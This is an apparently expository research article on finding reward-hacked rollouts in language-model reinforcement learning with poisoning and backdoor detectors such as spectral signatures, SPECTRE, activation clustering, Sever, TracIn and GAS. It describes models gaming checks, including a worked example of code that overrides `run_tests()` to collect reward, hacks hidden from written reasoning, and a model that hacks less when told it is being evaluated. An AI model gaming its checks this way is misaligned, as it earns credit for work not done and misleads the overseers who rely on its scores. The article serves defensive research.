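# Finding reward-hacking episodes in training data with poisoning-detection techniques

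## What is a reward-hacked rollout, and why compare it to a poisoned sample?

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing the job its designers wanted the score to measure. In language models it arises mostly during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore also learns from attempts that earned a high score through reward hacking.

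In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a training set, and the model trained on them learns behavior its developers never wanted. Researchers have built tools to find such examples in large datasets. Reward hacking is a different problem, but at first sight a reward-hacked attempt looks similar to a poisoned example, because it is a bad example among good ones and its score doesn't show that it is bad.

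### From prompt to update

A language model can already write text and code before reinforcement learning begins. Developers give it a prompt that states a task, and the model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. A scoring procedure gives the rollout a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less so. The cycle repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed model. The model being trained is called the policy, and it generates its own training data.

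In mathematics and programming, the scorer is usually a program called the verifier, and the reward is often just 1 or 0. For coding agents, developers typically supply a snapshot of a software project, a description of a problem in it and a hidden set of tests, and they treat passing the tests as solving the problem (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). The method scales because no human has to judge the result.

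The running example is a smaller coding task. The prompt asks for a Python function that finds the shortest path through a grid, and mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check it. The scoring program defines `run_tests()` with the test cases inside, executes the model's code, then calls `run_tests()` and gives a reward of 1 if no error comes back. This order is a flaw because Python lets later code redefine an earlier function. If the model's answer includes its own `run_tests()` that checks nothing, the scoring program calls that version and gives a reward of 1 whatever the rest of the code does.

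Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts of this kind and draws 16 rollouts for each, 1,024 in all. Early in training, nearly all of these rollouts are honest, meaning they don't exploit the flaw, though they may still fail the tests. A few, perhaps only one or two, happen to redefine the function.

### When the score and the task come apart

The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

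Researchers usually describe the gap with two quantities. The proxy reward, R̂, is the score that training uses, and the true reward, R, measures what the developers want, though often nobody can compute it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) defines hacking as a policy maximizing R̂ through loopholes and doing poorly on R as a result. Its practical test for a single rollout is whether the response earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the experimenter removes it. This is easy to check on the grid puzzle by running the model's solution against the original test cases in a separate program, where no redefinition can affect them, and seeing whether it still passes.

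A loophole can come from a faulty verifier, as in the grid puzzle, or from a prompt that leaks the answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a third source, small answer sets. On a multiple-choice question, a model can collect the reward by guessing, and training then reinforces the faulty reasoning that came with the lucky guess. A lucky guess is only loosely an exploit, but its effect on training is similar, since R̂ is high and the reasoning deserves no credit.

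Reward hacking can be explicit or implicit. In explicit hacking, the model's written reasoning mentions the exploit ("the checker only calls this function, so I can replace it"), and anyone who reads the rollout can catch it. In implicit hacking, the reasoning looks sound and leaves the exploit out. Wang, Joshi and colleagues produced clear cases by training models on math problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. One model made a mistake while working through a counting problem but still gave the number in the ID as its answer. In another setup, where the verifier accepted any negative number, a model reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer.

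The grid puzzle falls between these cases. The model's reasoning may discuss only search algorithms, but anyone who knows to look for the replacement `run_tests()` can find it in the submitted code. An experimenter can therefore label every rollout reliably, which makes the puzzle a convenient test case. The exploit is also easier to detect than in the leaked-answer case, where the text of the rollout may contain no trace of it.

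The edges of the definition are untidy. Suppose a rollout solves the puzzle correctly and also redefines `run_tests()`. By the removal test it is no hack, since the solution would have passed anyway, but the update reinforces the redefinition all the same. Researchers draw the line in different places:

- Gui counts attempts to obtain the answer, even in a sandbox from which it could not leak.
- Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, who audited passing runs on tests for AI agents, call a pass a violation only with evidence of a concrete bypass, of a knowing choice to use it, and of relevance to the grade. Other undeserved passes they label merely "unearned".
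- *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, instructed its judges that reading the test labels was not a hack in itself if the submitted solution did not embody the leak and performed near chance on held-out data.

People disagree about how to label runs even when the rules are fixed. Two members of the Luo team independently labeled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or hacked, and agreed on 31. Any accuracy figure for a detector depends on where its evaluators drew the line between these categories.

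With that caution, reward hacking remains common in late 2026, though rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google DeepMind. Low figures may understate how often a model cheats outside tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of rollouts in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

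These numbers describe finished models, and a model in the middle of training may behave differently. Gui tested coding models on 20 tasks from large open-source projects and found that attempts to recover the answer were rare on easy problems and clustered on the hardest ones. Models typically began with honest work and looked for the answer when that work stalled. This pattern matters for training because a common training method gives a single success the most weight on hard problems.

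### How much one hack counts

That method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Earlier practice relied on a second neural network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

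Here R is the rollout's reward, μ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Take a grid puzzle that is too difficult for the current policy. Fifteen of the 16 rollouts fail honestly and get 0. One redefines `run_tests()` and gets 1. The average is 1/16, or 0.0625. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.0625 × 0.9375, about 0.242. So the hacked rollout has an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.87, and each honest failure gets −0.0625 / 0.242, or about −0.26. (This follows the form of σ in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives 3.75 and −0.25.)

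When half the rollouts solve a puzzle, each correct answer has an advantage of exactly 1. The lone hack on the hard puzzle has an advantage of 3.87, so training reinforces it almost four times as strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage on questions where nearly all answers are wrong, or nearly all are right. Developers may well want this, because a rare success on a hard problem is valuable if it is real. But an honest solution to the hard puzzle would also have received 3.87, because the calculation does not depend on how a rollout got its reward.

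The effect adds up over the whole batch. Suppose ten of the 64 prompts are hard and each produces one hack, while rollouts on the other 54 split evenly between success and failure. The hacks are then 10 of 1,024 rollouts, a contamination fraction (the share of bad samples, written ε) of about 1%, but they account for about 4% of the total absolute advantage. If half of those 54 prompts are so easy or so hard that all 16 rollouts get the same reward, the hacks' share rises to nearly 8%, because a group with identical rewards has advantages of zero. Gui, while building training tasks for coding agents, looked for problems whose reward varied between attempts for a similar reason, since a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails.

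When GRPO scores only the final outcome, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, which matters for tracing a hack afterwards. The update that reinforces the fake `run_tests()` also reinforces the failed path-finding code above it and any comments in between. To restrain updates, GRPO clips the gain from shifting a token's probability far in one round and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but both apply to honest and hacked rollouts alike.

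The weighting also changes as the hack spreads. When 15 of the 16 rollouts on a prompt redefine the function, each has an advantage of 0.26, and the one remaining honest failure has −3.87. Training then mostly makes the honest attempt less likely. When all 16 hack, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, though by then the policy has learned the exploit. A hacked rollout from early in training can therefore matter far more than an almost identical one from later on.

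### Poisoned samples and backdoors

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes ordinary data poisoning as an attempt to make a model worse overall. A backdoor attack is narrower and harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, appears in the input. Poisoning the training data is one of several ways to plant a backdoor.

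In a standard example of data poisoning, a company trains an image classifier for self-driving cars on photographs from many sources. An attacker contributes pictures of stop signs with a post-it note stuck on them, labeled as 80 km/h speed-limit signs. The classifier learns to recognize signs from the clean pictures, but it also learns from the poisoned ones to associate the note with the speed-limit label. It still reads clean stop signs correctly, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the problem. When somebody sticks a note on a real stop sign, the classifier reads it as a speed-limit sign.

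The resemblance to the grid puzzle is fairly close. The reward acts as the false label, since it marks a bad example as good, and the loophole acts as the trigger. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of math problems, only some of which had a loophole, the model learned to hack where the loophole existed, much as a backdoored classifier misbehaves only when the note is present. This resemblance makes poisoning detectors, which look for bad samples by their traces in a network's activations or gradients, natural tools to try on rollouts.

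| | Poisoned sample | Reward-hacked rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces it? | An attacker, who inserts or alters it | The model in training |
| What does it teach? | Behavior the attacker chose; in a backdoor, tied to a trigger | Whatever earned the reward, wherever a similar flaw exists |
| What share of the data is it? | Usually small, and limited by what the attacker can insert | Often near zero at first; it can grow to most of the batch |
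| Is the dataset fixed? | Usually, once collection ends | No, the policy generates new rollouts at every step |
| Does anyone intend harm? | Yes, the attacker | No outsider does; the developers left a flaw by mistake |

The share of hacked rollouts can grow quickly. In the math experiments of Wang, Pham and colleagues, where the prompts also leaked the answer, hacked responses passed 90% at around step 20 of training. By then, the honest rollouts would be the unusual samples for a method that looks for a small minority.

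The last row of the table needs a qualification. The Luo team's audit requires evidence that an agent knowingly chose its exploit, and some rollouts do contain such evidence. But the fake `run_tests()` is harmful even without it, because a model that defined the function out of habit, with no belief about how the scoring worked, would receive the same reward and the same advantage of 3.87.

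## How do the main poisoning detectors work?

The main poisoning detectors also ignore intent and measure what a sample does inside the model, meaning the activations it produces or the direction in which it would push the parameters during training. Their designers tested them mostly on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Poisoned samples are easier to find in this setting because they usually have false labels, so the defender can search one class at a time for samples that don't belong there.

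### Spectral signatures

A poisoned image can look almost exactly like a clean one. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used triggers as small as a single altered pixel. Its detection method failed on the raw images but worked on the network's activations. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the false label. In the later layers, the poisoned samples therefore shift together, away from the clean samples of their class.

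The method finds the direction of this shift without any knowledge of the trigger:

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take one class. Run every training sample with that label through the network and record its activations at a late layer as a vector, R(x).
3. Subtract the class average from each vector, and stack the results into a matrix with one row per sample.
4. Compute the matrix's top right singular vector, v, which is the direction in which the centered activations vary most.
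5. Score each sample by its squared projection on v: τ = ((R(x) − average) · v)².
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other classes, then retrain from scratch.

The choice of v matters. When Tran and colleagues also scored samples by the length of their activation vectors and by their projection on a random direction, the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped heavily.

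The method discards many clean images because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images discards 375 from every class, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. The loss did little harm, and accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between about 92% and 93%.

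A lemma in the same work gives a condition under which the method is sure to separate the two groups. Let μ_D be the average activation vector of the clean samples in a class and μ_W that of the poisoned ones. Let ε, the poisoned share, be less than 1/2, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then separation is guaranteed if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Clean and poisoned samples are separated here if some cutoff on the distance along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples below it.

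The distance between the averages has to be large partly so that the poisoned group can determine v, the direction of greatest variance. The separation between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between their averages to the variance along the line joining them, so a small group adds little unless it is far away. At the lemma's threshold the added variance is 6(1 − ε)σ², which is more than 3σ² because ε is below 1/2. The spread within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction, so v has to point largely from one average to the other.

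The poisoned samples must also lie beyond nearly all of the clean ones. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, implies that at most a fraction ε of the clean samples can be more than σ/√ε from their average in a given direction. The poisoned group must be a few times further away than that, so the required squared distance is a multiple of σ²/ε.

Rare poison is therefore harder to find. The averages must be about 7.7σ apart at ε = 10% and about 24.5σ apart at 1%. Even when the guarantee holds, up to about half of the samples beyond the cutoff could be clean, because a share ε of the clean samples can be nearly as many samples as the entire poisoned group. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method can work at shorter distances when the data have thinner tails than Chebyshev's inequality allows, as real data usually do.

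In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues put a small colored mark on images from one class, labeled them as another class, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. They counted the attack as successful on a marked test image if the network assigned the image to that other class.

| False label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
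|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

In the top row, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived, nearly a quarter, but these were too few to reinstall the backdoor. After retraining, the network classified 2.0% of the marked images as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. This is a success for a defender who only wants a clean model, but it doesn't provide a complete list of the poisoned images.

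The rows with the most poisoned images left after removal are also the ones in which the network had learned the backdoor least well. This makes sense, since the activations separate poisoned images from clean ones only to the extent that training has amplified the trigger. Doubling the number of poisoned images made the attack stronger and the removal more complete.

Clean samples within a class can differ too, and v might then align with that difference instead of the poison. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added marked automobiles with that label. The method still removed every poisoned image. When they instead labeled marked pets as automobiles, it left at most six poisoned images.

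### SPECTRE: rescaling the activations first

Later tests found the weakness that the pets experiment was designed to detect but didn't. Photographs of deer may differ far more in their backgrounds than in whether they contain an altered pixel. In that case, v mostly measures background, and the method removes photographs of deer in unusual settings.

In *SPECTRE* (2021), Hayase, Kong and colleagues altered one pixel in pictures of trucks and labeled the pictures as deer. The table gives the attack's success rate after each defense and retraining.

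| Poisoned images among 5,000 clean deer | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the class. The method's failure with 250 is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, where attacks of similar strength left only a few poisoned images behind. Hayase and colleagues matched their network to the one in the original experiments, but they used a different trigger and different classes. Detection rates evidently depend a lot on such details.

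SPECTRE whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. If a direction still shows extra variance, the poison is probably the cause. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean samples (the covariance records how much the activations vary in each direction), but the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Hayase and colleagues therefore used a robust estimator, a method that a small share of outliers can't distort much.

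The method has four steps:

1. Project the activations of one class onto their top k directions of variation. In the original 4,096 dimensions, a robust estimate would require far more than the 5,000 samples in a class.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples robustly.
3. Whiten every sample's projected activations h: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Compute an outlier score for each sample and remove the highest, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples.

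The outlier score, which Hayase and colleagues adapted from earlier work on quantum entropy scoring, is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened samples, ‖Σ̃‖ is their largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The number α sets how heavily the score weights the directions with the most leftover variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. With 500 images poisoned by a single-pixel trigger, this setting left no poisoned images, whereas scoring by the top direction alone left 118. When they spread 62 poisoned images over three trigger pixels, scoring by squared length left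 22 and α = 4 left 5.

No single value of k worked for every attack, so Hayase and colleagues ran the method for many values and kept the one with the highest average score. They reasoned that correctly identified poison stands out strongly once the remaining samples define what is normal. They also used this average score to identify which class the attacker had chosen, and it was right for every attack with a success rate above 33%. This means a defender can avoid discarding samples from all ten classes.

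Much of the method's success came from robust estimation. With 250 single-pixel images, the method found 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. With 125 images, it found 0, 51 and 124.

SPECTRE still depends on the poison leaving some trace in the activations. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic training sets condensed from larger ones, and found a clear separation on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but none on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image collection, SPECTRE's accuracy never exceeded 50%, even with the search restricted to the class under attack.

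### Activation clustering

Activation clustering divides samples into groups, rather than ranking them along a line as spectral signatures does. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network can give a poisoned sample and a clean one the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign based on the sign's own features, but gives a stop sign with a post-it note the same label because it detects a stop sign and the note together. This difference should appear in the activations of the last hidden layer.

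Chen and colleagues train the network on all the data, record its activations, and sort the samples by label. They reduce each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which separates data into statistically independent parts. They need this reduction because distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. They then split each class into two clusters using k-means with k = 2, a standard algorithm that assigns each sample to the cluster with the nearer center.

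The algorithm always produces two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs some way to judge them. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly. If the defender expects at most 15% of a class to be poisoned, a cluster with no more than about that share is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer the samples are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well, which points to poison.
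- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the samples left out. Clean samples should mostly get their original label back. Poisoned ones should mostly get the label of the class they came from, so the marked stop signs turn back into stop signs.

The original results were close to perfect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues added a small pattern to some images and labeled each as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, their method sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no errors on the traffic signs, with either 15% or 33% poison. It also made none on film reviews, where 10% of the negative class consisted of positive reviews ending in the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

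Judging the clusters was harder. Most poisoned classes split about 85 to 15, in line with the share of poison, and their silhouette scores were mostly 0.13 or higher, while clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11. But one class, of warning signs with 30% poison, split 71 to 29 and scored 0.09. Two clean digit classes had split 70 to 30, and clean warning signs also scored 0.09, so neither size nor silhouette score reliably exposed the attack. Reclassification exposed it because the new network assigned 99% of the suspicious cluster to the classes the poison had come from. Chen and colleagues recommended reclassification as the best automatic test, but it requires an extra round of training and works only if the poisoned samples belong in another class.

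These tests used simple images, conspicuous triggers and a lot of poison. In the traffic-sign data, Chen and colleagues could not implant a backdoor when 10% or less of the data was poisoned. The method did much worse when Hayase and colleagues tried it on truck images with a single-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 82.0% of the time after they removed the flagged images and retrained the model, even though they had told the method which of the two clusters to remove images from. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also lists the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned activations don't separate well.

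In another negative result, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared the silhouette scores of image sets with and without backdoor samples. The two ranges overlapped almost completely, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the sets containing backdoor samples.

### Sever: the same score on gradients

While activations show how a model represents a sample, gradients show what the model would learn from it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's error. A sample's gradient lists how the loss on that sample would change with each parameter, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

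Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied the spectral score to these gradients. After ordinary training has produced parameters w, they compute every sample's gradient ∇f_i(w), subtract the average gradient, and find the top singular vector v of the resulting matrix. Each sample's score is

τ_i = ((∇f_i(w) − average gradient) · v)²

One detector removes the samples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats. The reasoning is that a small group of outliers can change the trained model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction, which produces a large singular value.

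Sever also guarantees, with high probability, that the final parameters are close to a point where the average gradient on clean data is zero, so small changes would bring little improvement. This holds if the variance of the clean samples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction. The error is of order σ√ε and does not grow with the number of parameters, which matters for models with millions of them.

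Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails. The filter's error rate was 3% without outliers. With 1% outliers, the most damaging attack on Sever raised it to 7.3%, while the most damaging attacks on the other defenses raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%. On a drug-design dataset with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

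At 3% outliers, though, six of 48 attacks on the spam filter did serious damage, and the worst raised the error to 13.5%. The score could not detect some of the outliers at first because the filter classified them correctly by a comfortable margin, so their loss and gradient were zero. After Sever removed other outliers and retrained, the filter began to misclassify the undetected ones, and their scores rose sharply. A third round of removal reduced the error for all six attacks to 7.4% or less.

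This weakness is more serious with backdoors. Tran and colleagues tried filters from robust optimization, citing Sever among others, and found that the filters could not reliably detect backdoored samples. They pointed out that these filters were meant for attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. Sever's guarantee covers performance on clean data, where a backdoored network does well, so such a network can satisfy the guarantee with its backdoor intact. Small gradients probably add to the problem, because by the end of training a network that has learned the trigger confidently predicts the false label, and the poisoned samples have hardly any gradient to score.

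### TracIn: tracing a behavior back to its samples

A defender who has seen the model misbehave can use influence estimation, which starts from one prediction and estimates which training samples were responsible for it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple influence estimation method called TracIn.

Take a training sample z and a target z′, the example whose prediction the defender wants to explain. A training step on z with step size η changes the parameters w by −η∇ℓ(w, z), where ℓ is the loss. If the step is small, the loss on z′ falls by approximately

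η ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, z′)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so training on z also improves the prediction on z′. It is negative when they point in opposing directions. TracIn adds up these amounts over every step that used z.

A full calculation would require the parameters from every step of training. Developers usually save only occasional copies, known as checkpoints, so Garima and colleagues defined a practical version that uses k of them:

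TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), for i = 1 to k

The small-step approximation held up well on a small digit classifier, where the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The checkpoints are a more likely source of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that relying on a few of them may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint was better at exposing mislabeled deer and frogs, while a later one was better at exposing mislabeled trucks. Checkpoints from the end of training tend to be less informative because the loss has flattened out and the gradients are small.

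TracIn was tested on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images mislabeled. Each wrong label was the incorrect class to which a trained model gave the highest probability. All the images were then ranked by self-influence, the score a sample gets when it is its own target. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for two older influence methods.

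This success does not carry over to backdoors. When z and z′ are the same, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, so self-influence is highest for samples that the model has trouble fitting. A photograph of a frog labeled "truck" is one such sample, but if it also contains a trigger that always goes with the label "truck", the model soon learns to fit it and its self-influence falls.

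### GAS: comparing directions and ignoring lengths

Supplying a separate target doesn't fully solve the problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) showed this with a deliberately easy test in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labeled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Without the added images, their answers on zeros were close to random, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. Yet neither TracIn nor any other standard method they tried consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential training images for a new zero, and one method ranked frogs at the top.

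Hammoudeh and Lowd traced the failure to what they call the low-loss penalty. If a is the network's output and θ its parameters, the chain rule splits a sample's gradient into two factors:

∇ℓ = (∂ℓ/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ)

When the network already predicts the sample's label confidently, the factor ∂ℓ/∂a is close to zero, which shrinks the whole gradient and therefore the influence score. The 150 zeros had low scores because the network had learned from them so well. They were easy to learn and reinforced one another, so for much of training their losses were several orders of magnitude lower than those of the photographs.

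The fix is to divide each gradient by its length, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call renormalizing. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Leaving out a constant for the batch size, the formula is

GAS(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)) / (‖∇ℓ(wᵢ, z)‖ ‖∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

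Suppose the target's gradient has length 1 at one checkpoint. A clean photograph has a gradient of length 10 that barely aligns with the target's (cosine 0.1), and a poisoned zero has a gradient of length 0.01 that aligns closely (cosine 0.9). TracInCP scores the photograph 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the zero 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it rates the clean image more than a hundred times as influential. GAS compares only the cosines, 0.1 and 0.9, and ranks the zero first.

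Dividing by the length of the target's gradient doesn't change the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it keeps a checkpoint where that gradient is very large from outweighing all the others in the sum. A similar imbalance occurs between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient. A variant called GAS-L therefore normalizes each layer separately.

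Renormalizing discards information, since a sample with a large gradient moves the model further in a single step. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge this but argue that the usual estimates give gradient length far too much weight, and their results on four published attacks support this. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one and close to the share of samples that are poisoned when the ranking is random. The ranges cover the different versions of each attack.

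| Attack | Poisoned share | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no trigger | 0.07% | 0.01–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Spoken digits, with trigger | about 1% | 0.30–0.90 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Photographs, with trigger | 1.5% | 0.26–0.81 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Photographs, no trigger | 0.2% | 0.46–0.60 | 0.85–0.96 |

The most striking result is the one on film reviews, where the model was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and 50 of more than 67,000 samples were poisoned.

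Hammoudeh and Lowd then removed the highest-scoring samples and retrained, repeating the process until the model classified the target correctly. This removed 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean data from the film reviews, but only 65.1% of the poison from the photographs without a trigger. Attack success on the chosen target fell to zero in every case because that was the condition for stopping. The effect on targets that weren't used in the removal is better evidence. Attack success across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% for the spoken digits, and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the photographs with a trigger.

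All of this assumes that the defender has a target. For the grid puzzle, the target might be a rollout in which a person caught the model redefining `run_tests()`. If the defender has no target, Hammoudeh and Lowd's wider framework, FIT, can search for one. It computes the GAS scores of all training samples for each of many candidate inputs. The scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, but for an input under attack, a small group of training samples scores far above the rest. FIT measures how far each score lies from the median, relative to a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, and ranks the candidates by how extreme their top scores are. On the film reviews, it nearly always ranked the true target first.

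These methods take a lot of compute. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and GAS requires one for every training sample at every checkpoint. Garima and colleagues reduced the computation in their CIFAR-10 test by using only the last layer, and FIT can make a rough first pass with a single checkpoint before examining the most suspicious candidates in full.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also list conditions under which their defense may fail. The attack may use too few samples to form a visible group, or its samples may seem to influence the target no more than clean ones. The poison may also make up so much of the data (they give 10% as an example) that poisoned samples are too common to count as outliers.

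## Which of the detectors' assumptions hold during reinforcement learning?

Hammoudeh and Lowd warned that their defense may fail when poison reaches 10% of the data, and reward-hacking episodes can quickly exceed that share in a reinforcement learning run. The main detectors also rely on four conditions that an image dataset meets with little effort: the bad samples resemble one another, each class has thousands of samples, every sample has a class label, and nothing changes during the analysis. Reinforcement learning weakens all four, some more than others.

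### Hacks can become the majority

A spectral detector scores each sample by its distance from the overall average, and this average moves as hacks spread. Let Δ be the distance between the average honest rollout and the average hacked one, measured in the network's activations. If a share ε of the rollouts are hacked, the overall average lies a fraction ε of the way from the honest average to the hacked one. Honest rollouts are then typically εΔ away from it, and hacked ones (1 − ε)Δ. The detector squares these distances:

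| Hacked share (ε) | Typical score of a hacked rollout | Typical score of an honest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81Δ² | 0.01Δ² |
| 50% | 0.25Δ² | 0.25Δ² |
| 80% | 0.04Δ² | 0.64Δ² |

When 80% of rollouts are hacks, the honest ones get the high outlier scores, so the filter discards them. Suppose a batch of 1,024 contains 819 hacks and 205 honest rollouts, and the defender still expects at most 10% hacks. The usual rule removes the highest-scoring rollouts, up to 1.5 times the expected number of hacks, which is 154 here. If the two groups are well separated, all 154 are honest, and the hacked share of the remaining batch rises from 80% to 94%. The defender can't detect this error from the scores, because they show a small group far from a large one whether the small group is hacked or honest.

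Hacks can make up most of a model's episodes during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. The models hardly ever hacked at first, but in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the hacking rate peaked at 80–90% during reinforcement learning and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero throughout, and six of eight models trained without the worked examples never learned to hack.

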